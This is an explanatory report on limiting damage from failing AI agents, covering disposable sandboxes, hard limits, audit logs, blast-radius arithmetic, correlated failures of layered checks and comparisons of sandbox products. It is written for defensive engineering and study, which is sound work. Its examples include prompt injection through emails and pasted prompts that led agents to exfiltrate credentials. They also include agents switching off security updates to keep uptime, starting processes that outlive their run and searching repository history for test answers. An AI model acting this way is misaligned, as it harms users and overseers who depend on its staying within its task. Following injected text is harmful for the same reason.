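# Limiting the damage a failing AI agent can do: disposable environments, hard limits and action logs

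## Agents, runs and blast radius

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, with little or no human approval between steps. The tools are ordinary programs and services, such as a command line, a file editor, a web browser or an email account. A person has to act on a chatbot's bad advice before it has any effect, but an agent acts on its own output and may take dozens of further steps based on a mistake before anyone checks.

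Companies have widened agents' access as the agents have become more useful. In the engineering account *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that access sufficient to take down an internal service is now routine among its developers, though it would have refused such access outright a year earlier. People who work on limiting damage assume that some agents with this sort of access will go wrong, so they focus on what a failing agent can reach, how long it can keep running and what record it leaves. Most of the methods are old. Operating systems have kept programs apart for decades, and Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that the model should be treated like a user in an operating system, as an untrusted party whose requests the system checks before carrying them out.

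### One run, step by step

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists four parts of an agent: the model, a harness, the tools, and the environment it runs in. The post uses "harness" to mean the instructions and guardrails the model works under. In Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a United Nations University report, the word means the software between the model's output and any outside action. Liu's sense is more useful here because software, unlike an instruction, can enforce a rule. In this report, the harness is the ordinary program around the model that passes it inputs, executes its tool calls and records them.

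*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows OpenAI's coding agent Codex through a small job, adding an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of file permissions and network access, the current working folder and, at the end, the user's request. It then sends the prompt to the model.

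The model sends back a tool call, which is structured text specifying a command to run, here one that prints the README. The command doesn't run until the harness reads the tool call and executes it. The harness then appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text to the model again. The next tool call might write to the file, and the one after that might check the result. Eventually the model returns a plain message with no tool call, and the harness hands control back to the user. A run is one such execution of an agent on one task, from start to stop. Bolin notes that a single turn of conversation can contain hundreds of tool calls.

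In this basic loop, the model's output determines when the run ends. Pirch and colleagues add a counter to the loop, so the harness stops after a maximum number of steps whatever the model returns. Codex's shell tool has a timeout, but the model supplies its value as a field in the tool call. This kind of limit is useful for slow commands but offers little protection against a misbehaving model.

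Files are exposed once the harness runs a command, which becomes a process on some machine with the rights of some account. On a developer's laptop with no further restrictions, that account can usually read other projects and saved keys as well as the README. The permissions message in the prompt doesn't change this. It only describes the sandbox, the restricted environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can touch. The operating system has to enforce those limits. Bolin also notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits, so one run can combine a sandboxed tool with several unrestricted ones.

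An agent needs credentials when a step uses another service, such as pushing code to a shared repository or querying a database. It is easiest to leave the keys where the agent's commands run. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of a hosted agent service that did this, with the harness, the log and the model's generated code all in one container (a packaged, partly isolated environment for running software). Any text that led the model to read its own environment could expose the keys. Anthropic's engineers moved the harness and the log out of the container. Now the set-up step uses the repository's key to fetch the code and configure the connection, so the agent can push and pull without handling the key. For other tools, a proxy outside the sandbox takes the credential from a vault and makes the call.

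The harness needs a network connection to reach the model, and tool calls may open others to download a package or read a web page. These connections bring in text that nobody has vetted and can carry data out. Egress control limits which outside addresses a sandbox may send data to.

### Blast radius

The blast radius of a run is the most damage it could do given what it can reach. The README job can at worst ruin one folder if it has write access only to that folder and has no network or keys. If the same job runs on a laptop where a configuration file holds the password to a live customer database, the blast radius includes the database, even though the task has nothing to do with customers.

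An operator can estimate the blast radius before the run starts, without forming an opinion of the model. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, derives blast radius from an agent's effective capabilities and adds that a warning in the prompt removes none of them. Backups don't reduce the blast radius if the agent can delete them along with the original data.

Likelihood is a separate quantity. Anthropic's containment account splits risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do, and reports that training and safeguards have pushed the likelihood down while the potential damage has grown with capability and access. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the split into a formula borrowed from bank lending, where expected loss is the chance of default times the share lost times the amount exposed:

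expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Blast radius has a slightly narrower meaning here. It counts the records, accounts, systems or dollars within reach, and severity is a separate factor. If each step carries a small chance h of a harmful action, the chance of at least one over T steps before review is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h at one in a thousand, that is about 9.5% for 100 steps and 18% for 200. By this formula, doubling the steps slightly less than doubles the probability, although the paper describes the growth as faster than linear. Liu does a similar calculation for everyday errors, in which an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one. That calculation assumes the steps are independent and doesn't account for mistakes the agent later repairs.

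Nobody knows h, because harmful actions are rare, conditions change, and attackers try to make any past estimate wrong, as *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* concedes. Blast radius is easier to determine, though not trivial. It includes permissions that an agent never uses in normal operation and any route from one key to a more powerful one, so an inventory of what the agent usually does will underestimate it.

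### Where failures come from

Anthropic sorts the risks by who or what starts the trouble. User misuse covers both malice and carelessness, such as a person telling an agent to run a destructive command they don't understand. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies in five countries, gives a more serious example. An organisation lets an agent install security patches and gives it broad write access. Someone outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

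Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that no one requested. The same guidance imagines an agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime, and which switches off security updates because they require restarts. Real cases can be more mundane. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an assistant that, while booking gym classes, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse it. Better models do not eliminate this source of harm, because Anthropic's engineers find that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are also better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid.

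Outside attackers can also make an agent do damage, typically through prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent has to read. For example, an agent searching an inbox might open an email that tells it to forward the last ten messages to a stranger, and a vulnerable model would comply. The weakness comes from how agents are built. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular agents, and all four put trusted and untrusted text into the same model input.

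Ordinary software faults also matter, though Anthropic's scheme has no obvious place for them. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 public agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or a tool with no effective bound. Their analyser flagged 74, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The most common pattern was unlimited retries after an error. In one NVIDIA template for a virtual assistant, when the model returns an empty reply, the code appends a request for a real answer and calls the model again, and it repeats this for as long as the replies are empty. Of the 68 faults, 65 could run up the bill for model calls.

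That is under 1% of projects, and the finding concerns what the code permits, so it doesn't measure how often agents actually run away. The figure is also an undercount, since the reviewers found seven more cases that the analyser had missed. The popular agent frameworks already offer iteration limits, but developers had left them out or put them somewhere that did not cover the loop. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports on running agents with access to email, chat and files. These agents fell into conversational loops that consumed resources, and after harmless requests they started background processes with no stopping condition, which can outlive the run that started them.

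The cause of a failure often makes little difference to someone trying to limit the damage. If a key never enters the sandbox, nothing inside can leak it, whether the cause is a careless user, an odd inference by the model or a poisoned web page.

### Why the model's good behaviour is not enough

Developers can influence what an agent tends to do through training, standing instructions and classifiers, which are smaller models that screen inputs or actions. They can also limit what it is able to do with sandboxes, permissions and spending caps.

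Model-side defences block most attacks and unwanted actions, but not all. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. A classifier that reviews the commands of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops roughly 83% of overeager actions before they execute. That makes it a useful filter, but a 17% miss rate is far too high if the classifier is the only protection for a production database. Written rules are weaker still, because they depend on how the model interprets them, and Pirch and colleagues point out that later text can override them.

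Some failures also give a model-side defence nothing to detect, because the harmful instruction comes from the legitimate user. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting in a prompt that looked like routine set-up work but included a step that sent cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 trials. This was one prompt in one exercise, so the figure is not a general failure rate, but other attacks can succeed for the same reason. Blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of the sandbox would have protected them regardless of who gave the instruction.

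An alternative is to have a human approve each step, as Claude Code did at first. Its users approved about 93% of the requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid.

The model's behaviour still matters, because a sandbox can't distinguish a good edit from a bad one in a folder where the agent is allowed to write. Tight limits also make the agent less useful. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the central difficulty as finding the tightest sandbox that still lets the agent finish its task. And boundaries are software with their own bugs and configuration errors, as shown by the series of sandbox failures that TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) collected from that summer. Liu wants both layers, the environment and the model. Anthropic agrees but puts the environment first, which seems right for anything whose loss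 would be hard to reverse.

### Three controls

A disposable environment is a sandbox that the operator creates for one run and destroys afterward. During the run, the sandbox limits what the agent can reach, usually along with egress control and scoped credentials, which are keys that work only for named actions and a short time. Destroying the environment removes altered files, planted instructions and stray processes. Anthropic's chat product runs the model's code this way, on the company's own servers and with a fresh file system for each session. This keeps the blast radius small, but it also limits the jobs the agent can do, because the agent has no access to the user's files. Destroying the environment also doesn't undo effects outside it, such as an email the agent has already sent.

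**How long can it run, and how much can it consume?** A hard limit is a cap that stops the run when reached, enforced by infrastructure the agent can't control. It can apply to minutes, steps, tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) or money. It stops endless loops and also caps T in the formula above, the number of steps that can pass before a person looks. It does little to prevent fast damage, since an agent with a one-hour limit can delete a database with one command in the first minute.

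An audit trail is the ordered record of what the agent did, under whose authority and with what result. The transcript is the part containing the model's inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and their results. An audit trail doesn't prevent damage by itself, but it can help people notice damage sooner, if someone is reading it, and work out what to repair. The agent must not be able to alter it, as the firewall-log example shows, so the six agencies recommend isolating agents where they have no write access to logs. Monitoring an agent can conflict with the first control. When Anthropic put its desktop agent Cowork inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), corporate customers found that the virtual machine also kept out their security-monitoring software.

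## What theory says about combining the three controls

### Confinement and least privilege

Much of the argument for containing agents dates from the 1970s, when computer scientists worried about ordinary programs that people wanted to use but didn't trust. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to somebody else's program. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong output as evidence, but if it passes the data to the program's owner, there is generally no sign of the leak. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

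A totally isolated program, one that calls no other program, can't leak anything, but it can't do much either, because even opening a file involves a call to the operating system. Lampson's more practical rule lets a confined program call others as long as they are also confined or the customer trusts them. The program must also be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next, or it could store the customer's data and leak it later. A disposable environment gives an agent something close to this property. Data can still leak through other channels. The program's owner has to receive a bill, for example, and the amounts on it can encode a few bits of the customer's data. Other programs can also pick up a signal from how heavily the confined one loads the machine. Blocking such signals completely can take a lot of resources, so Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some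 leakage and limit how much.

*Kairos* (2026), a security design for agents, is a modern version of the same idea. It treats the model, its tools, its memory and every process it starts as one untrusted unit, and all outside effects have to cross a few fixed channels for files, network and control. A monitor watches these channels, so it covers effects from both tool calls and scripts the agent wrote. The parts that enforce this have to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass and small enough to check. As in Lampson's work, some party still has to be trusted. *Kairos* counts the connection to the model's provider as internal and assumes that the provider isn't working with the attacker.

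*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, two of which matter most here. Least privilege means that every program runs with the smallest set of rights its job requires, mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. The reason for this default is that people notice the mistakes made under it. If an administrator leaves an address off a list of permitted ones, a user complains that the connection fails, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden addresses goes unreported because the connection works.

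Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. A phone app has a fixed purpose and a developer who can list the permissions it uses. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a language model can compute almost any function, and that often the only person available to set the policy is the user typing a request, who may know nothing about security. Agents therefore typically get all their tools for every task. If an agent nearly always has more permissions than the task needs, it is useful to ask how much harm the extra permissions allow.

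### A bound on the damage

A simple inequality captures most of what the three controls do:

damage ≤ min(R, r × t)

The damage a run can do is at most the smaller of R and r × t, where R is the blast radius (the damage within the run's reach), r is the fastest rate at which the run can do harm, and t is the time until something stops it.

Suppose an agent has write access to a database of one million customer records, and a bug in its plan makes it corrupt 50 records per second. With a hard limit of 20 minutes (1,200 seconds), it corrupts at most 60,000 records. If the log triggers an alert and someone stops the run after five minutes, it corrupts 15,000. If the agent is working on a copy that the operator then discards, it alters no real records, however long it runs.

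The 15,000 figure depends on a person or a program acting promptly on the alert. If the alert arrives at five minutes but the engineer on duty reads it much later, the figure is still 60,000.

The time limit also has to be shorter than the time the agent needs to delete the whole database. At 50 records per second, that takes about five and a half hours, so an eight-hour limit gives no protection. If a single command deletes all one million records in two seconds, even the 20-minute limit is too long. A limit under two seconds would save some records, but no useful agent finishes its work that quickly. A response to an alert would also come too late. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, notes that a single tool call can delete a production database or push a credential to a public repository. To limit harm this fast, the operator has to reduce R, by giving the agent a copy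 of the database or withholding permission to delete, or else check the command before it executes.

The rate isn't fixed either. An agent that starts ten helpers, each corrupting 50 records per second, could damage 600,000 records in 20 minutes. Capping each agent separately doesn't limit the total if agents can create more agents. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend themselves, has a theorem that an agent and all its descendants together stay within the root agent's budget, and that no child receives more authority than its parent had. A proof like this covers only spending that passes through the runtime, so it wouldn't cover what an agent spends directly using a key to an outside service.

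The inequality works best for damage that stops when the run stops. It works less well for leaks, because ending the run doesn't bring the data back, and other people can go on misusing it for years. Working on a copy of the customer database protects the real records from being overwritten, but the copy contains the same customer data, so the operator also needs egress control to prevent disclosure. Logs help less with leaks. Anthropic warns that after a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log may show only a successful, authorised call. Lampson made the same observation about leaks fifty years earlier.

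Damage to the real database may not stay at zero either. People run agents for the results, so at some point somebody copies the good changes into the real database, along with any errors they miss. The disposable copy lets them review the changes first, but they still have to find the errors themselves.

### Two meanings of "layered"

Security engineers use the terms "layered controls" and "defence in depth" for two different arrangements. In one, the controls complement each other by doing different jobs, as a car's brakes and seat belts do. In the other, the controls are redundant, meaning that one backs up another at the same job. A car has two separate brake circuits, for example, so that it can still stop if one of them loses pressure.

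The three controls mostly complement one another, as brakes and seat belts do. The disposable environment bounds R, the hard limit bounds t, and the log can shorten t. One control can sometimes partly replace another. If someone misconfigures the sandbox and the run reaches the real database, the 20-minute limit still keeps slow corruption to 60,000 records, but it doesn't stop the two-second deletion. If the time limit fails and the sandbox holds, the agent may run up a bill all weekend without altering any real records.

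The three controls also affect each other. A hard limit that stops a run halfway through an update can leave live data in an inconsistent state, which might be worse than letting the run finish. This hardly matters on a disposable copy, so the operator can set a much stricter limit there. The log has to be stored outside the environment, or the evidence will be lost when the environment is destroyed.

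Multiplying the controls' failure rates is a mistake because the controls do different jobs. If a sandbox, a time limit and a log each work 95% of the time, multiplying gives one failure in 8,000 runs, but harm can get through when the sandbox alone fails. If the agent then deletes a database table, the harm is done even if the time limit and the log both work.

### Backups that fail together

Multiplying failure rates does make sense for true backups. Suppose an operator puts three network blocks around a sandbox, one in the sandbox's operating system, one in a proxy and one in the cloud provider's firewall. Any one of them can stop a forbidden connection by itself. If each fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail at once with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

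*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticizes the common practice of recommending layers of controls without estimating how much each layer helps. It multiplies the layers' miss rates to estimate how often all of them will fail, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe the two extremes. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail under the same conditions, they fail together 10% of the time, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

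Real systems are somewhere in between, and reliability engineers have a standard way to estimate where. They call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats several controls at once. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* explains the most widely used model, which adds one parameter, the beta factor (β). This is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. The model assumes that a shared cause makes every component in the group fail.

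Take β = 0.1 for the three network blocks. Each block still fails 5% of the time. A tenth of that, or 0.5%, is the shared part, and when it occurs all three blocks go down. The other 4.5% is independent. The chance that all three fail is then roughly

0.005 + 0.045³ ≈ 0.0051

or about 1 in 200, which is some forty times worse than the independent figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 0.005. Extending the calculation to other numbers of blocks shows how little the later ones add.

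| Blocks | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | about 1 in 140 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | about 1 in 196 |
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | about 1 in 200 |

When a tenth of failures are shared, a fourth block adds almost no protection, and no number of further blocks would bring the chance that all of them fail below 1 in 200. Making the three blocks less alike helps much more than adding a fourth. With β halved to 0.05, the chance that all three fail is about 1 in 380.

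Rausand distinguishes the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why others failed with it. Two pressure sensors on the same pipe connection both fail when solids plug the connection. Two sensors calibrated by the same person may both be wrong by the same amount. For the network blocks, the coupling factor might be a list of permitted addresses that all three read from the same file, or one administrator account that can switch off all three. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, recommends backups that use different technologies, signal paths or power sources. It also treats independence and effectiveness as separate properties, because a very reliable barrier adds little if its rare failures coincide with those of the barrier next to it.

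The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 estimates β with a checklist of about 40 questions. The checklist produces values between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units of safety systems, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and the valves or switches they control. The 10% in the example is therefore at the top of the range for industrial hardware, and there is no obvious reason to expect software blocks run by one team from one configuration to do better. The model is also crude because it allows one block to fail or all of them, but never two out of three, so the table illustrates the general pattern rather than giving a forecast.

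Yang measured something close to this for agents by testing a layer of fixed rules and several language-model judges on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The rule layer missed 13.4% of these and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would have missed 1.1% together if their misses were independent, but they missed 5.2%. Fitting the beta-factor model to this pair gives a β of about 0.46, far above any value in the industrial checklist.

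Some of that overlap comes from actions that are hard to judge. Yang puts this share between 32% and 62%, depending on the method, and can't show how much of the rest comes from the judges being built alike. The cause makes little difference to an operator, since the dangerous action gets through either way. A more serious limitation is that nobody in the study adapted attacks to the checks. An attacker who knew the rules could phrase a dangerous action so that it triggered none of them. Even without an attacker, the rule layer missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set from a field its rules didn't target. Yang also added a pack of cloud-specific rules, which cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing new once three judges were in place, so a check's score on its own is weak evidence of what it adds to a stack.

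Having different people write the backups only partly prevents shared failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs for the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because the programmers all found the same parts hard. It also describes a newer test by Nogueira and colleagues with code from twelve AI models. A majority vote among five versions gave less than half the reliability gain that would be expected if the versions failed independently. An operator who asks one model to write all three network blocks should probably expect an even smaller gain.

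Shared causes matter for complementary controls too. If the harness enforces the sandbox, runs the timer and writes the log, one fault in the harness can remove all three, even though they bound different quantities. Pirch and colleagues found a smaller version of this problem in all four agents they examined, which enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. This risk supports OpenAI's 2026 call for independent controls, which conflicts with the advice in *Kairos* to concentrate trust in one small core. A small core is easier to check, but if it fails, every control that depends on it fails too. Operators need both a core they can check and protection against its failure, so I think the sensible compromise is a small core for enforcement, with the log and the power to stop a run held somewhere else.

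### The complexity objection

All of this assumes that adding a control can't do harm. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow (1999) argues that it can, because warnings and safeguards add to a system's complexity and may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown. In Perrow's theory, a system is interactively complex if its components affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and tightly coupled if a disturbance spreads before anyone can respond. Perrow held that a system with both properties will have accidents from time to time whatever its operators do, which is why he called such accidents "normal".

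Agents with many controls around them fit the description fairly well. In an early version of Anthropic's desktop agent Cowork, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and any failure during the machine's startup made the product unusable. Anthropic's engineers moved the agent's loop outside the machine and left only code execution inside. In another case, engineers investigating a working malicious prompt discussed it on the company's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read that chat. The investigation had exposed those agents to the attack. Anthropic also reports that its standard isolation software held up, while a proxy it had built itself to restrict outgoing traffic failed.

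Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept much of this. They repeat Perrow's example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium fitted as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, partly melting the core. But they object that redundancy is the only safety measure Perrow considers. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling, and these measures often make a system less complex. On their account, air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors with limited hand-offs and kept enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. Engineers also don't have to foresee every accident to limit its consequences, just as a ship needs lifeboats whatever might sink it.

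Perrow was closer to this position than the dispute suggests. Collins, in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, reads the book as advice to stop adding complexity and reduce the potential for catastrophe when something fails. Perrow later applied similar reasoning to disasters in general, and his proposal was very close to the argument for a small blast radius. *The Next Catastrophe*, a summary from CISAC, a Stanford security centre, describes it as shrinking targets to minimise damage, as well as protecting them.

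The objection therefore applies unevenly to the controls on agents. Taking a database key out of a sandbox removes a hazard and leaves less to go wrong. Discarding the environment after each run loosens the coupling between runs, because a fault in one run's files can't carry over to the next. A timer outside the agent is one of the simplest possible controls. A third or fourth network filter is the kind of addition Perrow warned about, and the beta-factor table suggests it would bring little benefit. Log pipelines are harder to classify because they add software and connections, but without them nobody finds out which of the other parts failed.

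Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that people still build tightly coupled systems because these often do more and work faster. An agent with direct access to the live database finishes sooner than one that works on a copy and waits for someone to review the changes. An organisation can use theory to work out how many records are at risk in each case, but not to decide how many it should be willing to lose for speed.

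## How environments discarded after each run work

To have an agent work on a copy, an operator has to build the copy, give the agent somewhere to run programs on it, and retrieve the useful changes. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that does this for coding agents, with enough detail on each step to serve as a worked example. The system is a first version, and the published tests come from its maker.

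### From image to patch

Tracekit Box runs the agent in a virtual machine that starts from a read-only image, a stored file system with an operating system and the tools the job needs. Anything the agent writes outside its working folder goes into memory and disappears when the machine stops. Tracekit Box also uses fixed versions of the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the virtual machine software, and checks each download against a fingerprint built into the program. Every run therefore starts from a known state, whatever happened in the previous one.

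The system then copies the repository's current files onto a separate disk, leaving out the version history and files that usually hold credentials, such as private keys. It withholds the history partly to protect secrets and partly because Anthropic has seen Claude models search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test.

The virtual machine that boots from these disks has no network card. Its only link to the outside is a direct channel to a service on the host (the machine it runs on). This service passes commands in and lets approved web requests out.

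The agent may need a GitHub token, for example to read the bug report. The real token stays on the host, and the agent gets a placeholder containing 32 random characters to use in its requests instead. A proxy on the host replaces the placeholder with the real token, but only in one field of the request and only for destinations the operator named in advance. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request.

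The agent can now work on the bug with little interference. A policy check covers commands sent from the host but not the programs those commands start, because the virtual machine is supposed to contain whatever they do. By default, the run stops after an hour.

When the run stops, the service closes the network first, so no data can leave during the shutdown. It then saves a patch, a text file listing the lines that the agent added and removed. The agent's edits sit on their own disk layer above the read-only copy, so the patch contains exactly what changed. The developer can read the patch before applying it to the real repository, and the system checks each file again before writing it. Changes to files that control later automation, such as build scripts, need explicit permission. A bad line in a build script is harmless once the sandbox is gone, but if the developer accepts it, it could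 run at the next upload with the company's credentials.

Deleting the environment is the easy part, once the operator has saved the records of the run somewhere else.

Ghosh reports that all 13 end-to-end checks passed on real hardware in 28.5 seconds, including the image download and boot. Feeding malformed input to the parsers exposed nine bugs, which are now fixed. The system still contains about 25,600 lines of new code, much of it in a custom proxy and host service. Like Anthropic's home-made proxy, this code probably deserves more suspicion than the standard virtual machine software.

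### What a sandbox shares with its host

A program can open a file or a network connection only through a request to the kernel, called a system call. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles these requests.

The lightest disposable environments use the host's kernel. On Linux, namespaces give a process a restricted view of the machine's files, processes and networks, and a filter limits which system calls it can make. Docker containers work this way. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a smaller tool that also relies on the host's kernel but doesn't need namespaces set up in advance. The tool can hold back a program's file changes until the user decides to keep or discard them. The weakness of all these environments is that they share a kernel, and *Aquifer* (2026) points out that a single vulnerability in it can compromise every customer on the same server.

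gVisor, which Google developed, puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) describes its two parts: Sentry handles the system calls, and Gofer passes file requests to the host. Sentry can answer most calls by itself but has to hand some to the host's kernel. It doesn't support every call either, so some programs that run in Docker don't run in gVisor.

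A microVM is a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own kernel. Firecracker, which Amazon's Lambda service uses, is the best-known example. The agent's code can damage the microVM's kernel without affecting the host's, and an attacker would also need a flaw in the virtual machine software to reach the host. A conventional full virtual machine also has its own kernel, but it emulates a whole PC, including firmware and USB. *What Is a Firecracker microVM?*, a page from the hosting company Fly.io, says full virtual machines take seconds to start and have a base memory overhead of hundreds of megabytes. They aren't necessarily safer than microVMs, because the extra emulated devices give an attacker more code to probe.

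In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) ran five sandbox products on one server with default settings and measured how much of the host each one exposed. They tried 28 ways of reading host details such as the processor model and disk serial numbers. The container product, Daytona, revealed ten of them and gVisor revealed two. One of the three microVM products revealed one, and the other two revealed none. During a data-analysis job, 62 different system calls reached the host's kernel from the container, 41 from gVisor and 13 from E2B, which uses Firecracker. Fewer different calls mean an attacker can reach less of the kernel, though the count doesn't show how many bugs the reachable part contains.

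Differences between products of the same type are almost as important. E2B's Firecracker process has a filter allowing 55 system calls, while the process of another microVM product, microsandbox, has no filter. E2B's self-hosted release had gone 399 days without updating its default Firecracker version. So a buyer who knows only that a product "uses microVMs" can't tell whether it includes the last year's security fixes.

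### Start-up time and overhead

In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) timed several kinds of sandbox on one machine, with the images already downloaded. They work for Edera, which sells a rival product, and the measurements date from January 2025, but few other comparisons test every sandbox on the same hardware.

| Type of sandbox | Kernel that runs the agent's code | Start-up time |
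|---|---|---|
| Lightweight Linux confinement (*Sandlock*) | the host's | under 10 ms (design goal) |
| Docker container | the host's | 0.57 s |
| gVisor | a substitute, backed by the host's | 0.68 s |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | its own | 2.4 s |
| Full virtual machine | its own | seconds (Fly.io's description) |

Moore and Zenla's Firecracker figure is higher than the boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds that Ghosh cites. They explain that they timed everything up to a running container, whereas the shorter figures cover only the virtual machine's boot.

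Most of the wait comes from fetching software. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container from an image that wasn't yet on the machine and that included three common Python packages. The container took 17.4 seconds to become ready, 15.0 of which were spent downloading and unpacking the layer with the packages. Choosing Firecracker over Docker added under two seconds in Moore and Zenla's test. An operator who wants faster starts would therefore probably save more time by reducing how much software has to be fetched than by giving up a separate kernel.

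The usual remedy is a snapshot, a saved copy of a running machine's memory that already has the packages loaded. In Sivaraman and colleagues' tests, restoring one took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds, depending on the package. But whoever makes the snapshot has to guess which packages the agent will need. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions they studied, the agent loaded new packages after its first step, because it chose each step after seeing the result of the last one. Their system keeps a set of small snapshots and picks the one that should start fastest for each piece of code.

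Set-up can take a large share of a job's time. Across 144 coding tasks, *AgentCgroup* (2026) attributes 31–48% of the total time to starting the container and the agent, about as much as the model's reasoning took.

Overhead during the run depends on the work. *Caging the Agents* (2026), on a healthcare deployment, says gVisor adds 2–5 milliseconds to each network connection and 20–40% overhead to sequential file reads. It calls the network delay negligible next to the 500–3,000 milliseconds the model takes to reply, and discounts the slower file reads because the model's reply doesn't have to wait for them. That's reasonable for an agent that mostly reads and writes messages, but coding agents spend much of their tool time running test suites, and programs that make many system calls slow down far more. In Moore and Zenla's web-server test, gVisor took 220 milliseconds, compared with 15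 for Docker.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic chose a different kind of sandbox for each of three products, depending on where the user's files are and how much the user understands.

The chat product claude.ai gives each session its own sandbox, a gVisor container. The container can't reach the user's computer, so the engineers worried mainly about protecting Anthropic's infrastructure and isolating customers from one another.

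Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine and has to edit real files. It uses sandboxing built into the operating system, Seatbelt on macOS and a namespace tool called bubblewrap on Linux. The agent can read files and can write inside the project folder, but has no network access by default. With these limits in place, Anthropic could drop 84% of the permission prompts. A process outside the sandbox determines whether to apply it to each command, so a tired user who approves the wrong exception can still let a command run unrestricted.

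Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic doesn't expect to judge shell commands. It runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, which contains only the folders the user chooses to share. Each folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. Six mechanisms isolate the virtual machine, and two of them operate outside its kernel, so those two would still hold if the agent took full control of the virtual machine. Keys stay in the host's key store, and the virtual machine gets a limited session token that Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's login.

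Only claude.ai's sandbox is fully disposable. Claude Code works directly on the user's files, and closing the program doesn't undo its changes. Cowork's virtual machine protects the rest of the computer, but edits in a shared folder change the original files. Access to the original files lets both tools do more useful work, but it also means the project needs to be under version control or backed up somewhere the agent can't reach.

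Many developers don't use even the lighter kind of sandbox. In an informal survey reported in *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), fewer than 40% of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in one. The respondents came from the researcher's professional network, a Zurich startup community and Georgia Tech, so the percentage could be quite different elsewhere. They complained about the work of setting up a sandbox and sharing files with it.

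### Hosted agents

Cloud services can make disposal the default, because the provider builds the environment away from the user's machine. The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex runs each task in a container, in two phases. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a set-up script with network access first installs what the project needs. The agent then works offline unless the customer has enabled internet access. The service removes secrets before the agent starts, so only the set-up script can use them.

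Installing software needs the open internet and sometimes a password, while the agent's own work often needs neither. If set-up runs first as a separate phase, a script that a person wrote handles the steps that need the most access, and the model makes its unpredictable choices later, when it has less access to misuse. The set-up script can still download a malicious package, which will be present when the agent starts work.

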